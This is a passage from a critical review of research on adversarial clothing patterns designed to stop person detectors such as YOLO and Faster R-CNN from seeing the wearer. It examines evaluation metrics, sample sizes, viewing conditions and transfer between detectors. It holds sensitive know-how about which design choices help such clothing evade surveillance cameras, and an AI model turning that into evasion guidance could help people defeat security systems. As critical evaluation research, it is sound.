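Averaging the success rates of individual videos prevents long videos from dominating the result. If the detector misses the wearer in 90 of 100 frames in one video and 90 of 300 in another, the ordinary ASR is 180/400, or 45%, while the SeqASR is the average of 90% and 30%, or 60%. The two scores are identical when all the videos are equally long, as in the simulated videos of Zhou and colleagues, which all had 218 frames. Despite its name, SeqASR doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so one long gap in detection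 can produce the same score as many short ones.

**Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR)** comes from finance, where it describes the average loss in the worst cases. Here it is the average confidence in the tenth of the frames where the wearer was easiest to detect:

CVaR = average over videos of (mean confidence in the highest-scoring 10% of frames)

A lower CVaR is better for the wearer. Only boxes with enough overlap count. CVaR needs no confidence threshold, and because it averages scores from several frames, a single outlier affects it less than it affects the video's maximum score.

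**Non-detection rate (NDR)** is the share of videos in which the detector never finds the wearer:

NDR = videos without a single valid detection / all videos

In the invented 300-frame clip, the SeqASR at a threshold of 0.3 is 67%. The CVaR is the average score of the top 30 frames, so it must be above 0.7. The clip adds nothing to the NDR at any of the three thresholds.

Zhou and colleagues define these scores inconsistently. For SeqASR, a frame is successful if the confidence is below 0.3 or the IoU is below 0.1. For NDR, the printed formula requires both the highest confidence in the video to be below 0.3 and the highest IoU to be below 0.1. Suppose the detector's best box fits the wearer well in every frame but never scores above 0.05. The video's SeqASR is then 100% because the confidence is low in every frame, but the video fails the NDR test under the printed formula because the boxes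 overlap the wearer too much.

Under the simpler description in words, a video passes if even its most detectable frame fails to produce a correct detection, so this video should pass. If the team's software follows the printed formula, the reported NDR could understate complete evasion. If the software discards low-scoring boxes first, the faint boxes in this example would not count and the video would pass. Other teams using NDR should state which version they mean.

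### What happened over whole walks

The supplement to the paper by Zhou and colleagues breaks down their 2,160 simulated videos and 200 filmed clips. The simulated videos cover five clothing designs. Each design has 432 videos, which show the figure from 36 directions at each of four camera elevations, against three backgrounds. The filmed clips add up to 192, not 200, and cover four versions of the team's own outfit. The team filmed each version from 12 directions, twice indoors and twice outdoors from each, for 48 clips per version. A clip lasts about three seconds and has roughly 180 frames.

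One of the four versions came from an optimisation that treated frames separately. Comparing it with the full design shows what sequence-level optimisation adds:

| Outfit and test | SeqASR | CVaR | NDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design, simulated | 94.7% | 22.0% | 73.6% |
| Without sequence-level optimisation, simulated | 86.1% | 41.8% | 43.1% |
| Full design, filmed | 86.2% | 51.6% | 39.6% |
| Without sequence-level optimisation, filmed | 71.3% | 77.0% | 4.2% |

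On film, leaving out sequence-level optimisation reduced the SeqASR by about a sixth but the NDR by almost nine tenths. The outfit then evaded detection in 71.3% of frames but almost never throughout a three-second clip. The CVaR, which is the detector's average confidence in the most detectable tenth of frames, helps to explain this. It was 77.0%, far above the detection threshold of 30%. Sequence-level optimisation lowered it to 51.6%, which is still above the threshold and consistent with the detector finding the wearer at least once in most clips.

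The percentages also suggest that the test used only 48 clips, since an NDR of 39.6% fits 19 of 48 and 4.2% fits 2 of 48. With that sample size, the 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 54% for the full design and about 1% to 14% for the version without sequence-level optimisation. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, at least if the clips are reasonably independent.

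The clip counts also weaken the earlier evidence that two of the versions rank differently in simulation and on film. On film, the version without a hat did better on NDR than the version without sequence-level optimisation, but only by 6 clips to 2. A difference of four clips could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that either version is better at complete evasion.

Zhou and colleagues also plotted the detector's confidence over a longer simulated walk of 327 frames. It stayed close to zero with their outfit, but swung repeatedly between low and high values with the 2022 texture by Hu and colleagues. The team chose this single example, but the overall results agree with it. In simulation, the 2022 texture had a SeqASR of 80.7% and an NDR of only 36.8%.

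### Why thousands of frames can be a small sample

The detector's misses in the filmed clips were not independent from frame to frame. If it had an independent 86.2% chance of missing the wearer in each frame, the chance of 30 misses in a row, or half a second at 60 frames per second, would be 0.862 to the power of 30, about 1%. The chance of missing the wearer in all 180 frames of a clip would be about 1 in 400 billion. The detector actually missed the wearer in every frame of 39.6% of the clips.

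The misses must therefore come in clusters, partly because neighbouring frames are so alike. Clips also differ from one another because the team filmed them from different directions and in different places, so a pattern may work throughout one clip and fail repeatedly in another.

If the detector missed the wearer in every frame of 19 clips, the published overall average of 86.2% implies that it missed the wearer in an average of about 77% of frames in the other 29. It found the wearer in the remaining 23%, or roughly 41 frames (0.7 seconds) per clip. The same calculation for the simulated videos gives about 20% of frames in videos with any detection. The outfit therefore did worse on film mainly because more of the clips contained detections, while the share of frames with detections in those clips was similar.

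The 48 clips contain about 8,640 frames, but because success rates differ between clips, those frames estimate the average success rate no more precisely than about 460 independent frames would. (A single independent frame with an 86.2% success rate has a variance of 0.862 × 0.138, or 0.119. The variance between the clips' success rates is at least 0.0125, because 19 clips were at 100% and the other 29 averaged 77%. Dividing 0.119 by 0.0125 and multiplying by 48 gives about 460.) The 29 clips almost certainly differed among themselves too, which would make the true figure lower. For the NDR, each clip contributes only one yes or no, so the sample size is at most 48.

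Filming at a higher frame rate would add frames without adding much information. Filming more clips in new places would help more, but it wouldn't show whether the clothing works on other people. The sample size for that question is the number of wearers, which was two in the filmed tests by Zhang and colleagues and five in those by Zhu and colleagues.

If a garment works on five out of five randomly chosen volunteers, the result is still compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with the garment failing on as many as 45% of people, because 0.55 to the power of 5 is about 5%. With two out of two, the limit is 78%. Volunteers in these tests are rarely a random sample, so even these limits are optimistic.

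### Choosing between frame scores and video scores

Per-frame ASR has some advantages. A team can calculate it from a modest number of still images, without needing the wearer's position in every frame of a long video. It allows comparisons with older work and with benchmarks that consist of separate images, for which an NDR doesn't exist. It also helps distinguish weak designs from each other when their NDRs are all close to zero. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, the outfit designed without a realistic cloth simulation had a filmed NDR of 2.1%, or one clip, compared with two clips for the version without sequence-level optimisation. Their SeqASRs differed much more clearly, at 56.6% and 71.3%.

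The per-frame rate is also the right measure for some uses, such as counting the people in a station by averaging over many frames. A detector that misses someone in 80% of frames will undercount them by about 80%, even though it finds them in the rest.

The usual claim about adversarial clothing is that it lets a person pass a camera unnoticed, and per-frame ASR is poor evidence for that. The outfit with an ASR of 71.3% had an NDR of only 4.2%. Whole-video scores are closer to the claim, but NDR can be too strict. A single frame that scores 0.31 turns a success into a failure, even if the systems that use the detector would ignore a detection lasting a sixtieth of a second.

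NDR also depends on the length of the clip. The filmed clips last three seconds, so someone who takes nine seconds to cross a room is in view for the length of three clips. If the outcomes of the three parts were independent, the chance of complete evasion would fall from 39.6% to about 6% (0.396³). If all three parts always had the same outcome, it would stay at 39.6%. The real figure would probably be somewhere in between, but three-second clips are too short to measure it. An NDR is therefore hard to interpret without the clip length and frame rate.

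None of these metrics measures how long the wearer goes continuously undetected. In a 300-frame clip with 30 detections, the detections might all fall in the last second, after nine seconds without any, or they might come every tenth frame, leaving gaps of only nine frames (0.3 seconds). If the two clips have the same confidence scores in a different order, their ASR, SeqASR, CVaR and NDR are the same. Huang and colleagues argue that continuous failure over consecutive frames is needed to compromise a surveillance system, and they optimised their clothing to produce long runs of misses. But the results they put first are a success rate and a drop in average confidence, which would be the same if the misses were scattered.

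Research teams could easily add the longest run of misses in each clip, in seconds. How long a run must be to matter depends on the tracker and the alarm rule. Teams could also avoid much of the argument over metrics by publishing the score and IoU of each person box in every frame, along with its clip and wearer. Anyone could then calculate the success rate for the threshold, overlap rule and gap length that matter for their own system.

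## How camera position, scene and wearer change the result

A garment's success rate is an average over the conditions the team filmed. Xu and colleagues reported an ASR of 57% for their filmed T-shirt against YOLOv2, but in extra tests with other people and places, the same design scored from 32% to 73%. Several teams have measured the effects of angle, distance or posture separately, but they seldom managed to change only one condition at a time, so many of the differences have more than one possible cause.

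### Turning away from the camera

In the extra tests by Xu and colleagues, the shirt worked well when the wearer was within about 20 degrees of facing the camera, and much worse at 30 degrees. They explain that part of the pattern is then out of view. A 30-degree turn would narrow a flat pattern by only 13% in the image (the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87), but on a curved chest it moves one edge of the print round the side of the body and leaves much of the rest at a steep angle to the camera.

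Covering the whole garment with copies of the pattern is a poor remedy, as a digital test by Hu and colleagues shows. A single optimised patch, shown whole, lowered YOLOv2's average precision (AP) from 100% to 35%. When the team tiled the same patch and cut random pieces from the result, the AP was 83%, because a random piece usually contains parts of several copies. Their 2022 texture, which they had optimised over random pieces, lowered the AP to 36%, so it was almost as effective as the single patch, whichever part of it was in view.

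In the filmed test, three people turned slowly in a circle, 2 metres from a camera mounted 1.38 metres above the ground. Hu and colleagues averaged the ASR over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so the score depends less on any one threshold. The T-shirt scored close to 100% from the front and back, and 74% on average. It was weakest from the sides, where less of the cloth faces the camera. This weakness matters for a camera that looks across a corridor, because it mostly records people side-on.

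Wang and colleagues report more even results for their 2026 camouflage, AdvTiles. In simulation, its ASR was between 95.2% and 99.7% at six horizontal angles. The side views need a correction because the detector also missed about half of the figures in random camouflage from either side, compared with 14% to 38% from the other angles. With random camouflage as the reference, Lian and colleagues' relative formula still gives AdvTiles 92% at 90 degrees. The same correction lowers the score of AdvCaT, the 2023 camouflage design, from 77% to 55% at 90 degrees and from 20% to 6% at 45 degrees.

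Wang and colleagues report that in filmed tests, the new camouflage had an attack success rate above 90% from most angles around the full circle, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The detector evidently detected real people seen from the side more easily than simulated ones. But the 90% figure excludes the weakest angles, which determine whether the wearer can turn all the way round without being detected.

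### Distance and apparent size

Xu and colleagues found that their shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera, and that beyond 7 metres the camera couldn't capture the pattern clearly. The texture by Hu and colleagues weakened over a similar range, with its average ASR against YOLOv2 falling from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at 7 metres.

The main reason is probably that the pattern covers fewer pixels at longer distances. Suppose a frame covers a height of 2.3 metres at a distance of 2 metres, and the software resizes it to 416 pixels high. A print 40 centimetres tall is then about 72 pixels tall in the image. At 7 metres, the frame covers a height of about 8 metres and the print is only 21 pixels tall. Its area in the image has shrunk to a twelfth, and fine detail has disappeared.

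Distance also makes people in other clothes harder to detect, which can hide some of the pattern's decline. The simulated results from Wang and colleagues include a control for this:

| Clothing | 3 m | 4.5 m | 6 m | 7.5 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTiles, ASR | 95.9% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 60.8% |
| AdvCaT, ASR | 65.2% | 40.8% | 42.0% | 33.5% | 29.1% |
| Random camouflage, ASR | 16.8% | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
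| AdvTiles, corrected for random camouflage | 95% | 93% | 90% | 60% | 42% |

Between 3 and 9 metres, the ASR of AdvTiles fell by 35 points, but the corrected figure fell by 53. At 9 metres, AdvCaT did slightly worse than random camouflage. The 2019 patch method seemed to improve with distance, from 1.4% to 28.1%, but probably because the detector missed more people who appeared small in the frame, whatever they wore.

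All of these distances depend on the camera as well as the clothing. A lens with twice the magnification produces nearly the same image from 8 metres as the original lens does from 4. The 4-metre limit therefore depends partly on the phone cameras and frame size that Xu and colleagues used. Results would be easier to apply to other cameras if teams also reported the wearer's height in pixels.

A pattern can fail at close range too. YOLOv3 has separate parts for detecting large, medium and small figures. In the photographs Hu and colleagues used to optimise their pattern, the part for medium figures produced 62.8% of the boxes, so the pattern may have worked mainly against that part. The people in their videos were too large in the frame for that part. The team therefore shrank every frame by half before running YOLOv3, and reported an average ASR of 70%. They gave no score for the original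 frames, which an ordinary camera system would have processed.

Designers can reduce this sensitivity by optimising over a range of sizes. When Yan and colleagues skipped this step for their drone camouflage, its digital ASR fell from 93% to 59%. Their filmed test doesn't show how well the step works at any particular distance, because the results combine footage in which the wearer's posture, the viewpoint and the distance all changed.

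### Camera height

Elevation is the angle at which a camera looks down on someone, from 0 degrees when the camera is level with the person to 90 when it is directly overhead. A camera 3 metres above the floor looks down on the middle of an adult's body at about 15 degrees from 8 metres away, 28 degrees from 4 metres and 65 degrees from 1 metre. Someone walking towards the camera passes through this range in a few seconds.

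Zhou and colleagues say that AdvCaT was effective near eye level in its original tests. They simulated it with the camera much higher up, against YOLOv3. The table gives the average share of missed frames per video (SeqASR) for AdvCaT and three other designs. The weakest of them, FnFAttack, comes from a study of attacks on trackers.

| Design | 40° | 50° | 60° | 70° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FnFAttack | 7.3% | 22.6% | 31.8% | 52.5% |
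| AdvCaT | 21.0% | 40.3% | 43.8% | 58.2% |
| 2022 texture by Hu and colleagues | 67.1% | 80.6% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Outfit by Zhou and colleagues | 87.2% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 95.7% |

Zhou and colleagues write that AdvCaT fails almost entirely from all these heights, which is hard to reconcile with 58%. But much of that 58% may not be due to the pattern. There is no plain-clothes result to compare it with, so the best available substitute is FnFAttack, whose score rose even more steeply. If the detector missed people in plain clothes as often as it missed the figure wearing FnFAttack, AdvCaT's corrected effect would be about 15% at 40 degrees and 12% at 70, compared with 86% and 91% for Zhou and colleagues' own outfit.

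Wang and colleagues tested lower elevations in simulation. AdvCaT's ASR was 47% at 5 degrees, 21% at 15 and 15% at both 25 and 30. At 15 degrees it was already slightly below the 23% for random camouflage, the control. The two studies used different detectors and rendering software, so their figures can't be combined into a single curve. Still, they suggest that AdvCaT loses most of its effect once the camera is well above eye level, and that the higher scores at steep angles come mainly from the detector's own difficulty with those views. AdvTiles' ASR fell much less, from 98.8% at 5 degrees to 88.9% at 30, the steepest angle Wang and colleagues tested.

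The elevations covered in the filmed test by Zhou and colleagues are harder to determine. They report an elevation of 65 degrees, plus or minus 10, with the camera 2.5 to 3 metres high and initially 3 metres from the wearer. At that height and distance, a camera points down at the middle of the body at roughly 30 to 45 degrees. The angle would reach 65 degrees only when the wearer was within about a metre of the spot below the camera. Either the elevation changed a great deal during each clip or the team measured it in some other way, so the filmed result can't be matched with one column of the table.

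Yan and colleagues optimised their anti-drone camouflage for elevation angles of 2 to 18 degrees, which is shallow for a drone. A drone 10 metres above the wearer would have to be at least 31 metres away horizontally to film from within that range. They don't report how the clothing performs from steeper angles.

### Posture, obstructions and crowds

Posture changes how the cloth folds and how much of it the body hides. Xu and colleagues filmed people from straight ahead, 1 to 2 metres away, to limit the effects of angle and distance. The shirt's attack success rate (ASR) was 63% when the wearer ran on the spot, 53% when they crouched and 32% when they sat. The researchers attribute the low rate for sitting to more of the pattern being out of view.

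The 63% result for running is higher than the 57% from the main filmed test, but the increase may not be due to running. The camera was close and directly in front, where the shirt works best. A fairer comparison would have used someone standing still in the same position.

Modelling the cloth helped much more in some postures than in others. Compared with a version of the design without the cloth model, it raised the ASR by 26 points for crouching, 11 for running and 6 for sitting. That would make sense if the model compensates for folds but not for parts of the pattern that the camera can't capture. Xu and colleagues also photographed wearers with a hand over part of the shirt. They note that both versions can fail when the hand covers a lot of the shirt, but give no success rate.

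Busy scenes seemed to matter less. The ASR was 73% in an office with people moving around, 65% in a car park and 54% at a crowded crossroads. Xu and colleagues conclude that clutter and crowds are probably their design's smallest problem. But their comparison shirt, designed without the cloth model, scored 69% in the office and only 39% in the indoor part of the main test. A new background alone is unlikely to have added 30 points, so the office videos were probably easier for the clothing in some other way, perhaps because the wearers stood closer or faced the camera more. This may also explain the main design's high score in the office.

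### Indoors and outdoors

Sunlight can wash out printed colours, cast shadows across a pattern and make a camera change its exposure. In the main test by Xu and colleagues, the shirt's ASR was indeed lower outdoors, and they attribute this to greater variation in conditions such as lighting. Hu and colleagues also compared indoor and outdoor footage, using a different shirt for each detector:

| Test | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
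|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 64% | 47% |
| Xu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 50% | 42% |
| Hu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 77% | 71% |
| Hu and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 76% | 64% |
| Hu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 91% | 95% |
| Hu and colleagues | Mask R-CNN | 83% | 88% |

The shirts by Hu and colleagues did slightly better outdoors against Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, a related two-stage detector, so being outdoors does not always weaken adversarial clothing. However, each of their figures comes from only three videos, one per wearer, so differences of 4 or 5 points could easily be chance.

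Light is not the only possible cause of the 17-point drop in the first row. Frame counts in the appendix to the paper by Xu and colleagues suggest that the outdoor figure comes from six videos on one street. That street was not in the footage used to optimise the pattern, but the lift and hallway in the indoor videos were. New surroundings alone don't seem to explain the drop, though, since the shirt scored 59% in a separate set of videos with new places and people. Sunlight doesn't seem to weaken printed patterns in general either, since the comparison shirts' scores fell much less, from 39% to 36% for the version without the cloth model and from 19% to 17% for the 2019 patch.

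To isolate the effect of light, a team could film the same walk in the same place at several times of day, each time repeating it in ordinary clothes as a control.

### Hats, garments and fabrics

The result depends heavily on how much of the body the pattern covers. In the test by Hu and colleagues, the 2022 texture had an average ASR of 89% on a dress, 77% on a T-shirt and only 29% on a skirt. The T-shirt figure matches its indoor result, so the garment comparison probably used only indoor footage. A texture with random colours had an ASR of 9%.

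In the test by Zhou and colleagues, the outfit's SeqASR fell without the patterned hat, from 94.7% to 70.9% in simulation and from 86.2% to 61.7% on film. They suggest that detectors rely heavily on the head to recognise and locate people.

That explanation is plausible, but a hat also covers the hair and changes the outline of the head. The team didn't report a test with a plain hat, which would have separated those effects from the effect of the pattern. Camera position probably matters too, because a hat takes up a much larger share of the visible body from above than at eye level. Hu and colleagues got close to 100% from the front and back with a T-shirt and no patterned hat, using a camera at chest height, so a hat may matter much less for a camera in that position.

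In Zhou and colleagues' simulated fabric test, the material made little difference to the earlier designs either:

| Design | Denim | Cotton | Chiffon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outfit by Zhou and colleagues | 91.0% | 90.1% | 92.2% |
| 2022 texture by Hu and colleagues | 79.9% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| AdvGAN, a 2021 patch | 41.3% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| AdvCaT | 38.6% | 39.3% | 39.7% |
| FnFAttack | 28.7% | 28.3% | 26.5% |

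In the paper's table, each earlier design's score varies by at most 4.1 points between fabrics, which doesn't support the paper's claim that they all degrade substantially when the material changes. The 2022 texture even does best on the softest fabric. AdvCaT scores about 39% on every fabric, so it works poorly but isn't sensitive to the material.

The new outfit's stability across the three fabrics is also less impressive than it seems, because the team optimised it for a range of materials that covers all three. Including some realistic cloth movement in the optimisation mattered far more, and the simulated SeqASR fell from 94.7% to 58.3% without it. Real fabrics also differ in how they take dye and reflect light, so denim and chiffon may differ more on film than in simulation.

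### Who wears the clothes

*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) examined how researchers choose test subjects by reviewing seven papers on adversarial patches, T-shirts, hats and glasses. Two of the papers tested their designs on one person each, and one didn't report how many people took part. The largest group had ten people. Only three papers gave any details about their subjects, such as age or gender, and only one mentioned race.

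Albert and colleagues asked research teams for missing details and learned that many of the wearers were the researchers or their friends and coworkers. They also found that clothing tests rarely varied the wearers' height and weight or how they wore the garment. None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or formal ethical approval. Albert and colleagues wrote their critique because advocates had approached several of them about using such techniques in dangerous situations, where a failure could have serious consequences.

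Albert and colleagues paid particular attention to papers with wide press coverage, so the seven they reviewed may not be typical of the field. They argue that the tests were too small and uniform to show whether adversarial clothing works differently on different people, but they don't show that it does.

Other results in this field give reasons to expect differences between wearers. The low ASR for sitting suggests that the same shirt might work badly for someone in a wheelchair. A ceiling camera views a child at a steeper angle than a tall adult at the same distance. Long hair can cover part of a pattern, and a shirt of a given size hangs in loose folds on one person and stretches on another. The size of each effect is unknown.

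Some later papers describe their wearers better. In 2022, Hu and colleagues reported that an ethics committee had approved their study and that the wearers were two men and one woman, aged 21 to 26. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave the ages and heights of their two actors, which were similar. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many people wore their outfit or describe them. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues used five volunteers, while Yan and colleagues filmed a single person. The groups are still as small as the ones Albert and colleagues criticised.

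Using few wearers can also distort comparisons between garments. Wang and colleagues show three people side by side, one in AdvTiles, one in AdvCaT and one in ordinary camouflage. Unless the wearers swapped clothes and repeated the walk, some of the difference between outfits could come from the people wearing them.

Albert and colleagues recommend including people of different genders, races, heights, weights, body shapes and physical abilities, especially people from the most heavily surveilled groups. They also ask journals and conferences to require researchers to state the limits of their tests prominently. A study that followed this advice would still need several people of each kind, since one tall and one short wearer differ in many ways besides height. Simulation could help identify which differences are worth testing on film. Software could vary the height and build of Zhou and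 colleagues' single figure, as it varied the fabric.

### Darkness, poor video and worn clothes

Researchers have rarely measured the separate effects of several conditions that are routine for surveillance cameras. Xu, Hu, Zhou, Wang, Yan and their colleagues all filmed their clothing, but their main papers don't report separate results for footage shot at night or in rain, footage with motion blur, compression or low resolution, or footage of layered or washed clothes.

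**Night and rain.** Wang and colleagues used software to turn 912 street photographs into sunny, rainy, dusk and night-time versions, then placed their simulated figure in front of them. They show examples of successful evasion in each condition but combine the scores. The software also adds the figure after the rain, so no drops fall in front of it and its clothes stay dry. Lian and colleagues' check with vehicle camouflage doesn't separate these conditions either, because it removed rain and darkness together with snow, fog and long distances.

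**Motion blur** removes fine detail from a pattern, but it can also make an ordinary person harder to detect, so its overall effect is hard to predict. Running on the spot, as in the posture test by Xu and colleagues, produces some blur, but probably less than running across a camera's view in poor light. Wang and colleagues cite *FAB-Attack*, a 2025 design for evading person detectors under motion blur.

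**Compression and resolution.** Zhou and colleagues recorded MP4 files at 1920 by 1080 pixels, so their footage almost certainly had some compression, as phone videos usually do. A surveillance system that stores weeks of video may compress it much more heavily, which tends to smooth away fine texture. Xu and colleagues used two iPhone models in their extra tests but averaged the results, so even the difference between those cameras is unknown. A team could test the effects of compression and resolution with little extra work by compressing, blurring or shrinking footage it has already filmed, then running the detector again on both the adversarial clothing and the control.

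A jacket, scarf or rucksack hides part of a pattern, as the hand does in the photographs by Xu and colleagues. A full-body texture should work better than a single chest print when partly covered, because the visible part can still have an effect. But the skirt's score of 29% in the test by Hu and colleagues suggests that a small visible area may not be enough.

**Wear and washing.** Designers choose printable colours and often allow for how printing changes them. Washing may then fade those colours, and wear can stretch or crease the cloth. Testers could easily check whether this affects the result by filming the same walk with the garment new and again after twenty washes.

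## How results change with other detectors, sensors and commercial cameras

Someone who wears adversarial clothing in public rarely knows which detector a camera runs, so the most relevant figure for them comes from a transfer test, which uses a detector the pattern was not optimised against. Early transfer results were low. In the digital test by Xu and colleagues, the T-shirt pattern optimised against YOLOv2 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 74% on YOLOv2, but 13% or less on other detectors. Newer designs transfer better, but their scores vary widely between detectors, and even between papers that test the same design on the same detector.

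### Why a pattern may fail on another detector

Detectors that differ in structure or training images respond to different combinations of edges, colours and shapes, even when they detect the same person. A pattern optimised on one detector will affect another only if the two have learned similar features, which is plausible because many detectors were trained on the same public photographs.

In a test by Huang and colleagues, a pattern optimised on YOLOv5 had an attack success rate of 87% on YOLOv2, but patterns optimised on YOLO models reached only 4% to 30% on Faster R-CNN. Patterns optimised on Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, reached about 74% on YOLO models, while patterns optimised on YOLO models reached 16% to 62% on Deformable DETR. Huang and colleagues conclude that patterns mainly exploit features shared within a family of detectors, and that differences in structure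 and training explain both the drop between families and the asymmetry. But the differences between two detectors are the same in both directions, so the asymmetry needs further explanation. Perhaps the YOLO models were easier to fool with any busy pattern. Testing a random pattern on every detector would show whether that is true.

Yan and colleagues' results don't fit the family explanation. The pattern they optimised on YOLOv8 scored 79% on Mask R-CNN and 54% on Faster R-CNN, but only 25% on YOLOv3 and 14% on YOLOv9. A good result on one YOLO version is therefore weak evidence about another.

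### How to read a transfer test

Researchers usually run every detector on the same images and arrange the scores in a matrix, with a row for each detector used in optimisation and a column for each detector tested. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses this layout for seven YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. When the row and column are for the same detector, the score is a white-box result. Only the other cells measure transfer, so averaging the whole matrix makes transfer look better than it is.

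Each column also needs its own control, since some detectors miss more people than others whatever those people wear. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) compares each detector's average precision (AP) on the optimised patterns with its AP on reference patterns. The optimised patterns lowered AP by about 37% of its reference value, on average, across several YOLO models.

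### The two headline figures for UV-Attack

*UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) reports results for a pattern optimised against Faster R-CNN and also tested on YOLOv8, to which the optimiser had no access. In a digital test on people without pose variation, with a minimum IoU of 0.1, the pattern's success rate was 98.4% on Faster R-CNN and about 49 points lower, at 49.5%, on YOLOv8. The paper also reports 92.7% on Faster R-CNN, but that figure is not directly comparable with the YOLOv8 result because it comes from a different digital test, which used simulated people in 1,000 varied poses and a minimum IoU of 0.5. The paper gives no YOLOv8 score for varied poses.

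The second test covered eight detectors. The table also includes AdvCaT, the 2023 camouflage design, which Li and colleagues call AdvCamou:

| Detector tested | UV-Attack, optimised on Faster R-CNN | AdvCaT, optimised on Faster R-CNN | UV-Attack, optimised on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 98.4% | 97.2% | 23.3% |
| Mask R-CNN | 93.5% | 92.2% | 31.6% |
| RetinaNet | 76.0% | 45.7% | 35.8% |
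| Deformable DETR | 68.2% | 67.5% | 48.0% |
| FCOS | 64.5% | 35.2% | 37.4% |
| YOLOv3 | 50.5% | 28.5% | 97.2% |
| YOLOv8 | 49.5% | 25.3% | 58.6% |
| SSD | 38.5% | 20.2% | 39.3% |

Mask R-CNN is essentially Faster R-CNN with an extra output that outlines each object, so the 93.5% is closer to a repeat of the original test than to a test on a new detector. UV-Attack and AdvCaT score almost equally on their target detector, but UV-Attack scores about twice as high on YOLOv8 and SSD, so a design's white-box score is a poor predictor of how well it will transfer to other detectors.

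Li and colleagues also had clothes made from the Faster R-CNN version and filmed them. With a confidence threshold and minimum IoU of 0.5, the ASR was 82% on Faster R-CNN, 78% on Mask R-CNN and 65% on Deformable DETR. The ASR on YOLOv8 depended heavily on the confidence threshold, and the ASR on SSD was relatively low. Elsewhere in the paper, the filmed ASR on the original target was 92% to 98% in one set of six scenes and 80% to 84% in another set of three, so no single filmed figure represents the design even on one detector.

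In these filmed tests, the pattern also had the advantage of being adjusted to each wearer, whom the team had recorded first. In a separate check, a pattern optimised for one person lost 20% to 35% of its success rate on somebody else. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in body shape and movement. A ready-made garment would likewise be worn by someone its pattern was not optimised for.

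### Five detectors and the same filmed clips

Zhou and colleagues ran five detectors on the same filmed clips of their outfit, which they had optimised on YOLOv3. The scores are average shares of missed frames per video (SeqASR):

| Detector | Simulated | Filmed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (target) | 94.7% | 86.2% | 8.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 95.0% | 84.1% | 10.9 |
| YOLOX | 84.8% | 80.9% | 3.9 |
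| SSD | 87.7% | 69.6% | 18.1 |
| Deformable DETR | 91.1% | 62.8% | 28.3 |

This is good transfer by the standards of the field, especially to YOLOv8. But the simulation poorly predicted which detector would do best on film. Deformable DETR missed the simulated figure more often than YOLOX or SSD, but missed the real wearer least often.

Image size may be one reason. The team rendered the simulated frames at 416 by 416 pixels, whereas Deformable DETR takes images of 1333 by 800. Enlarging a small frame adds no detail, so the sharper filmed clips may have helped the detector. Image size can't be the whole explanation, because SSD shrinks its input to 300 by 300 pixels and its score still fell by 18 points on film.

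Again, there is no plain-clothes control, but the weaker designs in the simulated test give a rough upper limit on the miss rate for plain clothes. Deformable DETR missed the figure in AdvCaT in only 18.0% of frames, and it would miss a figure in plain clothes no more often than that unless AdvCaT makes people easier to detect. Correcting for an 18% miss rate lowers the simulated 91.1% only to about 89%, so ordinary misses explain little of the transfer in simulation. The filmed clips have no such limit, and ordinary misses could account for a larger part of their 62.8%.

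### The same design in different papers

Yan and colleagues tested UV-Attack and AdvCaT as comparisons for their own anti-drone camouflage. They used the same confidence threshold as Li and colleagues (0.5) and built their simulated people from the same public dataset, ZJU-Mocap. These are the white-box scores on Faster R-CNN with a minimum IoU of 0.1:

| Test | UV-Attack | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
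| Li and colleagues, no pose variation | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| Li and colleagues, varied poses | 85.8% | 25.5% |
| Yan and colleagues, varied poses | 43.3% | 3.6% |

UV-Attack scored about half as much in Yan and colleagues' test as in the comparable test by its designers, Li and colleagues. The choice of IoU threshold can't explain the gap, because UV-Attack's score stays between 43% and 47% in Yan and colleagues' test at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.5, and between 86% and 93% in Li and colleagues' test.

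Differences in the test images are a more likely explanation. Two teams can start from the same dataset and still choose different poses, backgrounds, camera angles and figure sizes. Poses alone can have a large effect, as in the first two rows, where AdvCaT lost about 72 points when they varied. UV-Attack was less sensitive to pose and averaged 79% on five recorded movement sequences held out of its optimisation, so unfamiliar poses probably don't account for all of the fall to 43%.

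The size of the people in the frame could account for much of it. Yan and colleagues simulated a drone's view, in which people appear smaller. Their own design lost 34 points when they optimised it without varying the person's size, and UV-Attack may have lost a similar amount.

Yan and colleagues' results also suggest a problem with their reimplementation. They optimised UV-Attack once on Faster R-CNN and once on YOLOv8, and the YOLOv8 version scored higher on all eight detectors tested. On Faster R-CNN, it scored 52.0%, compared with 43.3% for the version optimised on Faster R-CNN. The version optimised on a detector normally scores highest on that detector, so the Faster R-CNN optimisation probably went badly. If so, the 43.3% understates what UV-Attack can do even under their conditions.

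Yan and colleagues don't say whether they ran the published UV-Attack code or wrote their own version. It is also slightly unclear whether both teams used the same detector. In their lists of test models, both papers cite the 2015 publication on Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN. Even if both teams meant the same model, their copies may have been trained differently. If the teams exchanged pattern files and test images, each could score the other's pattern without recreating it, which would settle most of these questions.

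The same table contradicts Yan and colleagues' conclusion that their design consistently outperforms the others, both on its target and in transfer. The conclusion holds for the versions optimised on Faster R-CNN, but among those optimised on YOLOv8, UV-Attack scored higher on five of the eight detectors.

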